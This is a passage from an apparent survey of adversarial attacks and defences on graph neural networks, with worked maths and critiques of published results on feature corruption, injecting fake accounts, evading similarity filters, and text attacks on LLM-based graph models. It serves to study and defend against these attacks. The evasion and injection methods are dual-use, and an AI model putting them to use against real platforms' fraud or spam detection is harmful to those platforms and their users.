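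Combining the networks with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced over-robustness without reducing accuracy or ordinary robustness. The same paper also proved that for a newly added node, one classifier can have both the best possible accuracy and the best possible robustness, as the paper defines it. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* likewise found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness in its experiments, where more accurate defences also tended to be more robust.

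The objection is strongest where edges help define the class, as in predicting which community someone belongs to. It is weaker for fake accounts, because an account that befriends fifty genuine users is still fake, and a moderator who investigated it would still label it fake. In the artificial graphs, too, the edits don't change the node's label, only which label is most likely given the data.

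An attack that misleads even the best classifier still succeeds from the operator's point of view. The operator can prevent it by limiting who can add edges, but not by training better on the same data.

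## Corrupting the neighbours' features or planting new neighbours

An attacker who can't change existing edges may still control an account near the target and edit its features. The effect on the target's margin depends on the account's influence coefficient and how much the attacker can change its signal. An attacker with no account in the neighbourhood can create one, choose all its features and try to link it to the target.

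### One corrupted account

In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) measured the damage an attacker can do with a single node. They trained two-layer networks on clean graphs and kept the weights fixed. For each test node, the attacker could then change the features of one other node.

The attacker uses the gradients of the model or of a close imitation. On Cora and CiteSeer, where features are 0 or 1, the attacker flips the feature with the largest gradient, recalculates the gradients and repeats until the target's prediction changes or the budget runs out. The budget is 1% of the features, or 14 words on Cora and 37 on CiteSeer. PubMed's features are word frequencies, and the attacker can change 5% of them by up to 0.04 each. The fourth dataset is a Twitter network with an average degree of 45.6, where the model predicts whether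 a user is hateful. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in per cent.

| Node whose features change | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| Random node at least two hops away | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Random node within reach | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| Two random nodes within reach | 67.8 | 42.2 | 69.9 | 84.8 |
| Node with the largest gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
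| Neighbour with the fewest neighbours | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| The target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

On the three citation networks, corrupting the target's own features does the most damage and corrupting nodes two hops away does the least, as influence coefficients would suggest. On Cora, corrupting the neighbour with the fewest neighbours does about twice as much damage as corrupting a random node, and an attacker can find that neighbour without any knowledge of the model. It also does more damage than corrupting the node with the largest gradient, probably because a gradient describes only small changes and the attacker makes a large one.

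On Twitter, corrupting the least-connected neighbour does far more damage than corrupting the target. This fits the earlier calculation that a new neighbour's coefficient can exceed the target's own when the target has many neighbours. But the Twitter figures are noisy, because the accuracy of 55.8% varied by about 11 points between runs and there were only 249 test users.

The budgets also differ between datasets, which makes the columns hard to compare. Finkelshtein and colleagues say they let the attacker change fewer words than an average node has, but the average CiteSeer paper has about 33 words and the attacker can change 37. On Twitter the attacker can change 1,000 words, about twice the average user's vocabulary in the dataset. Some of CiteSeer's apparent fragility may come from its larger budget.

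Most of the damage comes from adding misleading evidence. Setting a random node's features to zero on PubMed lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.8%. Each extra attacker node lowers accuracy by a fairly similar amount, as the linearised model predicts. With one to five random attacker nodes, PubMed accuracy was 74.3%, 69.9%, 66.9%, 63.2% and 59.7%.

The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that an attacker can force the model to give any target a chosen label. Causing a prediction of the attacker's choice is much harder than causing any wrong prediction. When the attacker had to produce a specific wrong class, attacking through a random node succeeded for 9% of targets on Cora, 22% on CiteSeer and 13% on PubMed. Attacking through the neighbour with the fewest connections succeeded for 17%, 31% and 17%.

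Finkelshtein and colleagues also let the attacker add or delete one edge instead of changing features. When the edge had to touch a randomly chosen attacker node, accuracy fell to 70.5% on Cora, 48.2% on CiteSeer and 59.7% on PubMed, although another table in the paper gives 65.1% for PubMed. When the attacker could choose any edge in the graph, accuracy fell to 29.7%, 11.9% and 15.3%. On these sparse networks, one well-chosen edge lowers accuracy more than a limited edit to the target's own features. On Twitter, a well-chosen edge left accuracy at 82.0%, so a well-placed account was much more useful to the attacker there.

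Other architectures gave similar results, except that GIN, a network that adds up neighbours' representations instead of averaging them, appeared more vulnerable to a change in one random node's features than in the target's own. Its accuracy on Cora was 57.7% without an attack, 20.4% when the attacker changed the target and 14.9% when the attacker changed one random node. This exception may well be a misprint, because the same table gives 32.5% for two random attackers, who should do at least as much damage as one, and GIN's PubMed figure for attacks on the target is identical to GraphSAGE's in the next table.

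Existing defences did little against this attack. Adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data, lowered accuracy on PubMed from 78.5% to 76.0% without an attack and also lowered it slightly under attack. Finkelshtein and colleagues suspect that the defence doesn't generalise because the training set has only 60 labelled nodes. A GCN with Soft Medoid aggregation, a relative of the Soft Median, did worse than an undefended GCN, and one random attacker on Cora reduced the defended model's accuracy from 78.8% to 48.8%. Evidently, a defence against a few unusual edges doesn't necessarily help against corrupted features that arrive over an existing edge.

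### Corrupting an account two or more hops away

A random node two hops away lowered Cora accuracy by only four points in that study. In Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, such nodes succeed almost every time. The two studies differ mainly in how much the attacker may change. (Despite the word "poisoning" in the title, the weights stay fixed, so this is an evasion attack.)

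The attack, called PoisonProbe, looks for the smallest change to one node's features that makes the model give the target a chosen class t. If x is the corrupted node's original feature vector, x′ its new one and Z the target's scores before the softmax, the attack minimises

$$\|x-x'\|_2+\lambda\,\max\Big(0,\;\max_{i\neq t}Z_i-Z_t\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second becomes zero once class t has the highest score. An outer loop lowers λ after a success, to look for a smaller change, and raises it after a failure. Each feature can take any value between 0 and 1. Takahashi tried 200 random combinations of target, class and corrupted node for each distance, with these success rates in per cent.

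| Layers in the GCN | Distance to the target | Cora-ML | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hop | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 hops | 92 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 hops | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 hops | 54 | 87 |
| 3 | 4 hops | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 hops | 17 | 64 |

Success drops sharply beyond k hops, as the locality result requires. The remaining success rates of 8% and 6% on CiteSeer therefore can't be effects of the corrupted features, and Takahashi doesn't explain them.

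The high rates at two hops depend on very loose limits on the size of the change. With a limit of 1.0, the rate at two hops was about 40% on Cora-ML and 80% on CiteSeer. Even that limit is generous, because it allows an attacker either to flip one word or to move all 1,433 features by 0.026 each. If the features have weights of similar size, the second change moves the signal about 38 times as far. Someone writing text can only add or remove whole words, so PoisonProbe shows how sensitive the model is to distant features but is weak evidence of what such an attacker could do.

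Takahashi also gives a way to choose which node to corrupt using only the graph. It scores each node two hops from the target by adding up 1/degree for each mutual friend. The score therefore favours routes through friends with few connections. It closely resembles the influence coefficient, in which an intermediate account's degree counts in full. On Cora-ML, choosing the node this way raised the success rate for changes of size 1.0 from about 40% to 65%. The top-ranked node was the one that needed the smallest change for 85% of the targets on Cora-ML and 90% on CiteSeer.

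Corrupting a distant node makes it harder for an attacker to go unnoticed because it changes more predictions besides the target's. On Cora-ML, changing a direct neighbour also altered the predictions for a median of 4 other nodes, compared with 13.5 when the changed node was two hops away. A distant node needs a larger change to affect the target, and that change has an even greater effect on nodes closer to the corrupted one. Adding a penalty for these side effects helped only slightly.

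### The separation principle

To change the prediction for one target node, the best neighbour to corrupt is usually one with few connections. Mafi and colleagues found that an attacker who can edit the whole graph should make the largest changes to nodes with many connections. Both results are correct because the attackers have different aims.

The graph-wide attacker adds a matrix ΔX to the features and wants to move the outputs of a linearised GCN as far as possible:

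$$\max_{\Delta X}\;\|\hat{A}^k\,\Delta X\,W\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Delta X\|_F^2\le\gamma$$

The budget γ limits the sum of the squared changes, which for 0-or-1 features equals the number of flips. The norm in the objective is the spectral norm, the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The solution is

$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt{\gamma}\;s\,w_1^{\mathsf T},\qquad s_u=\sqrt{\frac{d_u+1}{\sum_j (d_j+1)}}$$

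where w₁ is the direction in feature space that W stretches most. Every node changes in the same direction, and the size of its change is proportional to the square root of its degree plus one. The node pattern s depends only on the graph and the feature direction w₁ only on the weights, which is why Mafi and colleagues call the result a separation principle.

A short proof uses the fact that the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. The norm of Â^k is 1, the norm of ΔX is at most √γ, and the norm of W is its largest stretching factor σ₁, so no attack can achieve more than √γ σ₁. The formula above reaches this limit because one layer of averaging leaves the pattern √(d_u+1) unchanged:

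$$\sum_{u}\hat{A}_{vu}\sqrt{d_u+1}=\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v+1}}=\sqrt{d_v+1}$$

where N(v) is the set of v's neighbours. Any other pattern loses some of its size, or at best keeps it, as it passes through the layers. Since s survives every layer intact, the best pattern over nodes is also the same at any depth.

To see why a graph-wide attacker prefers celebrities, consider a one-layer GCN and an account u whose friends all have degree D. Its coefficient on one friend is 1/√((D+1)(d_u+1)), which falls as u gains friends. But u reaches d_u + 1 accounts, counting itself. If we ignore the small difference in its own coefficient, its total influence is

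$$\frac{d_u+1}{\sqrt{(D+1)(d_u+1)}}=\sqrt{\frac{d_u+1}{D+1}}$$

which rises as u gains friends. A newcomer with one friend has seven times as much influence on that friend as a celebrity with 99 friends would have. The celebrity has seven times as much influence in total. An attacker with one target wants the newcomer, and an attacker who wants to disrupt the whole network wants the celebrity.

Mafi and colleagues derive the single-target version too. If the attacker controls the nodes in a set C, the degree pattern gives way to the influence coefficients:

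$$\Delta x_u\;\propto\;[\hat{A}^k]_{vu}\,(w_c-w_y)\qquad\text{for } u\in C$$

so each node changes in proportion to its coefficient on the target v, in the direction that favours the rival class c over the correct class y. Nodes more than k hops away get nothing.

In the four-account path, an attacker who controls v's friends a and b would split the change between them in the ratio of their coefficients, 0.222 to 0.340. To reduce v's margin of 0.815 to zero, it must lower a's signal by 1.10 and b's by 1.68. Under this kind of budget, the combined change has size √(1.10² + 1.68²) ≈ 2.01. An attacker who controls only v must lower v's signal by 2.10, which is a slightly larger change and also takes the signal below −1. Corrupting the two friends is slightly more effective here because two moderate changes use less of the budget than one large one.

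Experiments with real word features gave similar results. Mafi and colleagues used the formula to build SepAttack, which flips the 0-or-1 features with the highest products of influence coefficient and weight. With five flips per target, it succeeded for 23.0% of targets on Cora when it edited the target and 19.0% when it edited only the target's neighbours. On CiteSeer the rates were 19.5% and 15.5%. Nettack, also limited to changing features, succeeded on Cora for 19.5% of targets when it edited the target and 16.5% when it edited only the neighbours, but on CiteSeer for only 10.5% and 10.0%. Access to the neighbours is therefore nearly as useful as access to the target, at least for an attacker who can edit every neighbour. Either way, changing five words fails for about four in five targets.

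To test whether both parts of the formula matter in the graph-wide attack, Mafi and colleagues replaced each in turn with a random vector. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in per cent, and all the attacks in it had the same budget.

| Node pattern | Feature direction | Cora | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | 82.6 | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| Degree-based | Random | 82.6 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
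| Random | Best | 81.1 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Degree-based | Best | 65.4 | 28.1 | 42.4 |

The feature direction clearly matters, but the evidence for the degree pattern is weaker than it looks. The random pattern contains positive and negative numbers, so it moves some nodes towards the wrong class and others away from it, and averaging over neighbours cancels much of the change. When Mafi and colleagues changed every node by the same amount in the best direction, the attack was only 3 to 10 points weaker than with the degree-based pattern. Most of the damage in the last row therefore comes from moving all the nodes the same way, and allocating the change by degree adds a modest improvement.

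They also report strong results on three small networks of university web pages, where linked pages often belong to different classes. But they give the largest eigenvalue of Â for these networks as 2.2 to 2.3, whereas it is always 1 for an undirected graph. The theorem can't explain the attack's success on these networks.

A defender can use the same formula. SepAT, Mafi and colleagues' training method, calculates ΔX* at each training step and penalises the model if adding or subtracting it changes the outputs. It raised accuracy under SepAttack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on CiteSeer, but lowered accuracy without an attack by 0.5 and 1.7 points. On PubMed the gain was only two points. Mafi and colleagues did not test the defence against attacks in other directions, which an informed attacker would try. The damage from an attack also depends heavily on the set-up,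 since the same nominal budget left an undefended GCN with 65.4% accuracy on Cora in the previous experiment and 16.0% in this one, which used a different training split.

### Choosing accounts without seeing the model

A real attacker cannot edit every account. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* studies which few accounts to corrupt to cause the most misclassifications when the attacker knows the graph but cannot see the model's weights or predictions. The attacker can corrupt 1% of the nodes, but none of the best-connected 10% or 30%, because well-connected accounts, such as those of celebrities, are hard to hack.

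The random-walk result of Xu and colleagues makes this possible. A node's importance score is the sum, over all targets, of the probability that a walk from the target ends at that node, much like PageRank's score for a web page.

Corrupting the nodes with the highest scores greatly increased the model's loss but caused surprisingly few misclassifications. Suppose accounts P and Q each have an influence of 0.3 on targets 1 and 2, account R has an influence of 0.15 on targets 3 and 4, and the model misclassifies any target that receives more than 0.1 from corrupted accounts. P and Q have the highest scores, but corrupting Q as well as P only increases the loss on two targets the model already misclassifies. Corrupting P and R instead makes the model misclassify all four. The paper therefore adds a correction that removes targets from the calculation once a chosen node covers them and avoids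 choosing two adjacent nodes.

Ma and colleagues replaced this correction with a more principled one a year later. A target's threshold depends on its margin and on the weights, neither of which the attacker knows, so they treat the thresholds as random. If a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to some number a, the expected number of misclassifications from corrupting a set of nodes S grows in proportion to

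$$\sum_{v}\min\Big(\sum_{u\in S}P_{vu},\;a\Big)$$

where P_vu is the random-walk probability. Influence on a target beyond a counts for nothing, which automatically discourages choosing both P and Q. Choosing the best set exactly is still too hard in general. But this sum has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee for repeatedly adding the best next choice applies here. The same problem arises in marketing, where a company looks for a few people whose recommendations will persuade the most others, and is known there as influence maximisation.

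The guarantee applies to the expected value under an assumed distribution of thresholds, and real thresholds may be distributed quite differently. It also covers only the choice of nodes. To choose which features to change, Ma and colleagues trained 20 GCNs of their own on the same dataset and selected the 2% of features that mattered most on average. An attacker would need labelled data or good domain knowledge to identify such features.

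*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) chooses the nodes and the feature changes together. It trains a linearised GCN as a surrogate and uses it to calculate, for each candidate account and each node within its reach, the feature changes that most favour a wrong class. This is easy in a linear model, because each feature should go to its highest or lowest permitted value, depending on the sign of its weight. The attacker then keeps the changes with the largest effects. The candidate's score is the number of nodes it can push into the same wrong class, and its final feature change combines the changes that appear most often across those nodes.

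They observed that the best changes for different nodes were very similar. This fits the linearised score, in which only the weights determine how features rank for a given pair of classes.

The table gives a GCN's accuracy, in per cent, for each method when the attacker corrupts 1% of the nodes and can't choose any of the best-connected 10%. Yang and colleagues tested their own version of the earlier method.

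| Choice of nodes | Cora, tests by Ma | Cora, tests by Yang | PubMed, tests by Ma | PubMed, tests by Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Random | 77.6 | 82.6 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| Highest permitted degree | 73.4 | 80.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Influence maximisation | 68.8 | 83.5 | 69.5 | 81.8 |
| GAIM | – | 67.6 | – | 61.1 |

The tests by Yang and colleagues may overstate GAIM's large advantage over influence maximisation. In those tests, influence maximisation does less damage than choosing nodes at random, whereas Ma and colleagues found it much more effective than random choice. The two groups may have used different feature changes, or Yang and colleagues' reimplementation may have a fault. On Cora, GAIM's result is only about one point better than the result Ma and colleagues reported for their own method. GAIM's advantage on PubMed is more convincing, at about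 eight points.

Tailoring the changes to each node seems to strengthen the attack. GAIM lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 67.4%, but only to 77.7% when Yang and colleagues gave every chosen node the same feature change. GAIM also works on larger graphs. On Reddit, corrupting 0.1% of the nodes lowered a GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1%, although the attacker could set features to the most extreme value anywhere in the dataset. On Flickr, a network of images, accuracy fell less, from 51.9% to 44.5%.

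### Planting new accounts

All these attacks need control of an existing account, which usually means stealing one or persuading its owner. In node injection, the attacker instead registers a new account, writes its features from scratch and links it to the graph. Linking may be the only step that needs permission.

Suppose an attacker creates an account z and persuades v, in the path c–a–v–b, to accept it as a friend. The new account's coefficient is 0.265, equal to b's, since each has v as its only friend. If z's signal is zero, v's margin falls from 0.815 to 0.712, only because adding z changes the other accounts' coefficients. If z's signal is −1, the margin is 0.446 and the prediction stays correct. If z's signal is −3, the margin is −0.084 and the model misclassifies v.

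One planted account is therefore enough if nothing limits its features, but the attacker needs more if the features must stay within the range found in ordinary accounts.

| Signal of each planted account | Margin of v with one account | Accounts needed to flip the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.084 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.446 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 0.579 | 11 |

An operator can easily impose such a limit. If each feature is a 0 or a 1 that records whether an account has ever used a word, repeating the word changes nothing. If the features are raw counts, the operator can cap them or rescale each account's features to add up to one. A cap on the number of different words also matters, because an account that uses every suspicious word in the dictionary can have an extreme signal even with 0-or-1 features.

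Finkelshtein and colleagues tested the attack on PubMed with few restrictions. They attached a new node to each target with a single edge and let the attacker optimise the new node's features. The GCN's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 10.1%, compared with 46.3% after a limited edit to the target's own features.

The new node's position explains only part of this. If everyone has four friends and the target gains a newcomer, the newcomer's coefficient is 0.19. That is nearly three times the 0.07 for each of the target's other friends (if they share no friends with the target), but less than the 0.24 for the target itself. The rest of the difference probably comes from the features. Finkelshtein and colleagues state no separate limit on the planted node's features, and a new account has no honest history to dilute the misleading evidence.

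Attacks that inject nodes differ mainly in how they choose the links and features. Mafi and colleagues describe several. NIPA (2020) uses reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error which links to add. TDGIA (2021) chooses links based on the graph's structure, then optimises the features with gradients from a surrogate model. G2A2C (2023) needs no gradients. It learns from the target model's predictions, using one network to propose changes and another to estimate how well they will work. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* continued this approach in 2026. An attacker who can see only the predictions has to query the model many times, which a platform may notice.

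### Making planted accounts look ordinary

A planted account with extreme features is easy to spot because it differs so much from its neighbours. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) argues that injecting nodes is more powerful than editing existing edges against an undefended model, but that this power comes partly from destroying homophily (the similarity between linked nodes) around the target. Defences that remove or ignore links between dissimilar nodes can therefore undo much of the damage.

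For the attacker, they propose HAO, a term added to the attack's objective that rewards planted nodes for resembling their neighbours. HAO weakens the attack against an undefended model but strengthens it against one with a similarity filter. In the path example, suppose the operator deletes any new link between accounts whose signals differ by more than 1.5. Since v has a signal of +1, a planted account needs a signal of at least −0.5 to keep its link. The attacker then needs 11 accounts instead of one, and suddenly gaining 11 new friends is itself suspicious.

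Most injection attacks also set the new node's feature values directly. On a social network or in a citation database, a real attacker has to submit text, which the operator's software converts into those values, and there may be no readable text that produces the desired ones.

WTGIA, the most practical attack in *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024), first chooses which words the planted node should contain and then has a language model write a passage around them. Including more of the chosen words makes the attack stronger but the text less natural. The paper also reports that a defender can weaken the attack by converting text into numbers differently, or by having a language model classify the text directly. An attacker who optimises a text for one set of features therefore can't count on it working against a model that uses another.

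This limits how far the strongest injection results apply to text-based platforms. The 10.1% on PubMed comes from an attacker who set the feature values directly. An attacker can often do the same in a payment network, where a feature might be the amount transferred, so the laboratory result applies better there.

### Certificates that intercept messages

A similarity filter can fail against an attacker who knows how it works. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee that holds even if the attacker can set the corrupted accounts' features to any value. The guarantee relies on stopping most of those accounts' messages before they reach the target.

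As with the edge certificates, the operator takes a majority vote over many random copies of the graph. In each copy, it deletes every edge with probability p and replaces each account's features with a fixed placeholder with probability r. A corrupted account can affect a copy only if it keeps its features there and at least one route of k or fewer edges to the target survives. Let R be the probability of this. In every other copy the model's output is the same whatever the attacker writes, so if the winning class had a share g of the votes before the attack, its share afterwards is at least

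$$g' \ge g-R$$

If this is above one half, the prediction can't change. For example, if p and r are both one half, the model has two layers and g is 0.8, the guarantee holds whenever R is below 0.3.

| Accounts the attacker controls | R | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| One friend of the target, with no friends in common | 0.25 | Yes |
| Two such friends | 0.44 | No |
| One account two hops away, with one friend in common | 0.125 | Yes |
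| Two such accounts, through different friends | 0.23 | Yes |
| One account two hops away, with three friends in common | 0.29 | Yes, narrowly |

The guarantee covers more accounts at a distance than among direct friends, because a longer route is more likely to lose an edge. Extra routes help the attacker, so tightly knit groups are harder to protect. Scholten and colleagues found that deleting some edges beforehand can greatly improve the guarantee, since it leaves fewer routes.

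But messages from uncorrupted nodes disappear at the same rate. With these settings, the target receives a given friend's real features directly in only a quarter of the copies, and a vote share as high as 0.8 is harder to achieve when the model has so little information.

This certificate assumes that the attacker changes features but not edges, so it doesn't directly cover planted accounts. The operator can use the edge-deletion certificate from the previous section for those. If a copy loses every link between the planted accounts and the original graph, the target's prediction in that copy is the same as if the accounts didn't exist. The earlier example, with 90% of edges deleted and a 95% vote, therefore protects against up to six planted accounts with one link each, whatever their features.

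## Corrupting the target's own features

A GCN's prediction for a node usually depends more on that node's own features than on any other single record. The size of the difference depends on the network's design and the target's number of neighbours. How far an attacker can exploit this depends largely on whether they own the target's record.

### How much the target's own record counts

In a two-layer linearised GCN where every node has d neighbours, the target's own features have (d + 1)/2 times the weight of those of a neighbour with which it shares no neighbours. This ratio is 2.5 at Cora's average degree and about 33 at Penn94's. As d grows, the target's features have less influence on the prediction overall, but more relative to any one neighbour's. When degrees vary, a neighbour with very few neighbours of its own can have a larger coefficient than the target.

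On the four-account path c–a–v–b, removing the self-loops from a two-layer network raises the coefficient on the target v's own features from 0.389 to 0.75, because a two-step walk from v must then either return to v or end at c. With three layers and no self-loops, that coefficient is zero, because every three-step walk from v ends at a or b.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of each representation bypasses the averaging over neighbours. The table gives the coefficient on the target's own features in linearised models, for graphs with no triangles where all nodes have the same degree. In the skip-connection row, each layer outputs the average of its input and the usual GCN output.

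| Design | 4 friends | 66 friends |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, two layers | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| GCN without self-loops, two layers | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| GCN without self-loops, three layers | 0 | 0 |
| GCN with skip connections, two layers | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Classifier that ignores edges | 1 | 1 |

The target's own coefficient has a similar floor in the PageRank-based model of Klicpera and colleagues, where it never falls below α, however many friends the target has.

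GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbours'. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, write its layer as

$$h'_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1 h_v + W_2\,\mathrm{aggr}\{h_u : u \in N(v)\} + b\big)$$

where aggr is a sum, mean or maximum over the neighbours and b is a trained vector. Because W₁ and W₂ are different matrices, training determines how much the node's own features count. The same word can even be evidence for a class when the target uses it and against that class when a neighbour does. An attacker therefore can't assume, as in a GCN, that the best word to add is the same at every node.

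The limiting case is a classifier that ignores edges. No neighbour, link or planted account can affect its prediction, but anyone who edits the target's record controls its whole input. Ignoring edges also lowers accuracy, by 26 points on Cora in Kipf and Welling's comparison.

Experiments with text attacks fit this pattern. *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models(LLMs)* (2024) found that a GCN resisted these attacks much better than a network that ignores edges, and that the attacks succeeded more often on nodes with few neighbours. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), an attack on node texts lowered a GCN's accuracy only from 85.5% to 84.2%, but GraphSAGE's from 85.0% to 73.9%. Changing edges lowered the GCN's accuracy to 78.7% and GraphSAGE's to 76.4%, so the text attack harmed GraphSAGE more than the edge attack did, while the reverse was true for the GCN. GraphSAGE's separate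 weights are a plausible reason, although the two models differ in other ways too.

### The owner and the outsider

When the target node is a user's account, its owner can change its features directly. An outsider must break into the account, persuade the owner or tamper with the operator's records. Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a user in St. Petersburg, Russia, who wants a model to place the account in St. Louis. That user can write in another language, post at different times and fake the location tag. Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, describe an author who chooses the publication date of their own paper to influence how a model classifies it.

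Owners can't change a record however they like, because it still has to serve its purpose. Adding material is usually easier than removing it. A malware author can pad a program with unused code but can't remove the part that steals passwords. A spammer can surround an advertisement with harmless sentences, but people must still be able to read it and follow the link. A fraudster can change a payment's timing or description, but the money still has to arrive.

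Suppose every account in a spam ring has a signal of 2 for "fake", and each harmless word that one spammer adds lowers that spammer's own signal by 0.3. If every account has four friends, the spammer needs 7 added words to flip the prediction of a classifier that ignores edges, 17 with the skip connections in the table, and 34 with the ordinary two-layer GCN. If every account has 66 friends, the numbers are 7, 26 and 447. Adding edges to new friends would then be a better attack on the GCN than adding 447 words from a vocabulary of a thousand.

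An operator who knows that spammers can only add words could train a linear model in which no word counts as evidence for "genuine". Adding words would then never help spammers avoid detection, but the model would lose whatever it could have learned from ordinary vocabulary.

Some features matter so little to a record's purpose that its owner loses nothing by changing them. Liu and colleagues studied one of these, the length of a username, in a network of Amazon users whom a three-layer GraphSAGE model classified as fraudulent or not. Their verifier turns the trained network into a set of constraints, then uses a solver either to find a permitted change that alters the prediction or to prove that none exists. When usernames could have any length from 1 to 10, it found a length that altered the prediction for 29.1% of nodes. Across the attributes of the Amazon data and a similar Yelp dataset,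 changing a single attribute altered up to 75.8% of predictions.

These percentages are upper limits on what one owner could achieve, because the constraints allow the attribute to vary at every node within three hops, not only at the target. The sample also included honest users, for whom a changed prediction is a false accusation rather than an escape. It left out every node with more than 200 others within three hops, so the percentages are weak evidence about well-connected users.

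### When new content means a new class

If someone rewrites a paper on neural networks so that it is about databases, a model that changes its prediction to "databases" is right. The objection that an attack may change the correct class is stronger for features than for edges, because in a citation network the class describes the paper's text.

*ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, tested 13 models that classify nodes in graphs absent from their training. In its text attack, a language model rewrote the texts of 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes at once. The language model was told to move each text away from the node's predicted class and from the classes most common among the node's neighbours, while keeping a similar length and fluency. The limits on length and fluency don't require a text to stay on its original topic.

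| Type of model | Average loss of accuracy, text attack | Average loss of accuracy, edge attack |
|---|---|---|
| GNN makes the prediction | 8.3% | 18.4% |
| Language model, graph described in words | 21.2% | 3.1% |
| Language model, graph encoded as special inputs | 20.3% | 2.5% |

The losses are relative to each model's accuracy without an attack. The attack rewrote the texts of 23% of the test nodes, averaged over the three strengths. If it chose nodes at random and each rewrite affected only its own node, then roughly nine in ten rewrites of correctly classified texts caused misclassifications. This high rate suggests that many texts really had changed topic. Three stronger language models lost over 22% of their accuracy, while the older Vicuna-7B lost 16%. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to misleading text, but stronger models should also detect a real change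 of topic more often.

The objection fails when the edit does not change the true class. The user who fakes a location tag is still in St. Petersburg, padded malware still steals passwords, and a fraudster with a longer username is still a fraudster. For spam, it depends on the edit. A spammer who hides the advertisement among harmless sentences is still sending spam, but one who has to delete it to get past the filter is not, so the filter has worked.

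It also fails when readers can't see the edit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* tested two such edits, replacing letters with look-alikes and reordering the stored characters without changing the displayed text. With changes limited to 10% of the average text length, reordering did far more damage to both language models tested than Metattack's edge changes did. The resulting mispredictions are errors by any standard, though an operator could probably prevent many of them by converting text to a standard form first.

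### Experiments that change only features

Much of the evidence on feature attacks comes from changing many nodes at once, which no single owner could do. For example, Xu, Lanier and colleagues did this on Cora, CiteSeer and HellaSwag. HellaSwag is a collection of short texts, which they converted into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), linking texts whose embeddings were similar enough.

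Their evasion attack changed the embeddings of the best-connected nodes together. On Cora, accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when each embedding could move by a distance of 0.1, and to 32% at 0.2. Another table in the paper gives 1% for the same limit of 0.1, so the exact figures are unreliable. A poisoning attack moved every node's embedding e towards the overall average ē:

$$e' = (1-\lambda)\,e + \lambda\,\bar{e}$$

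Accuracy on Cora stayed at 88% or more for every λ tested up to 0.9, then dropped to 31% at 0.92. The high accuracy up to 0.9 isn't surprising, because for any λ below 1 the formula shrinks all differences between nodes by the same factor. This preserves the pattern of differences, so a model trained on the shrunken embeddings can still learn it.

Neither attack produces text that a user could post. The edges of the HellaSwag graph also stayed fixed, although they were based on embedding similarity. An operator who rebuilt the graph after the attack would therefore get different edges.

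Later work has attacked the text from which a language model computes a node's features. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) perturbed node texts before training and measured accuracy over the whole test set. Text attacks did much less damage than edge attacks, and in several cases accuracy improved. The paper suggests that message passing softens the effect. Text attacks matter more when a language model makes the prediction itself. In *TrustGLM* (2025), text attacks on Cora succeeded up to 46.8% of the time against LLaGA, but 24.2% of the time against GraphTranslator, which relies more on the graph.

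The single-target experiments in the previous section are a better guide for an owner who edits one record. SepAttack succeeded in about one in five cases by changing five words at the target.

### Feature certificates

The worst feature attack is easy to find in a linearised GCN. It is harder to find when the network has a ReLU, because the effect of flipping one feature can then depend on which others are flipped.

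In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) consider an attacker who can flip at most Q features across the target and its neighbours, and at most q at any one node. They solved the problem by making it easier for the attacker in two ways. Features can take any value between 0 and 1, and a ReLU's output can be anything in a small region around its true value. For example, if a hidden unit's input lies between −1 and 3, an input of 0 can produce any output from 0 to 0.75, whereas a real ReLU would give exactly 0.

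The relaxed attacker can do everything the real one can and more, so the prediction is safe if the relaxed attacker can't make the margin negative against any rival class. If the relaxed attack succeeds, its flips may also work on the real network, which would prove the prediction unsafe.

Zügner and Günnemann also used the certificates in training by penalising the model whenever the guaranteed margin was too small. The table shows the percentage of nodes with a certificate for Q = 12 and the accuracy on unlabelled nodes.

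| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
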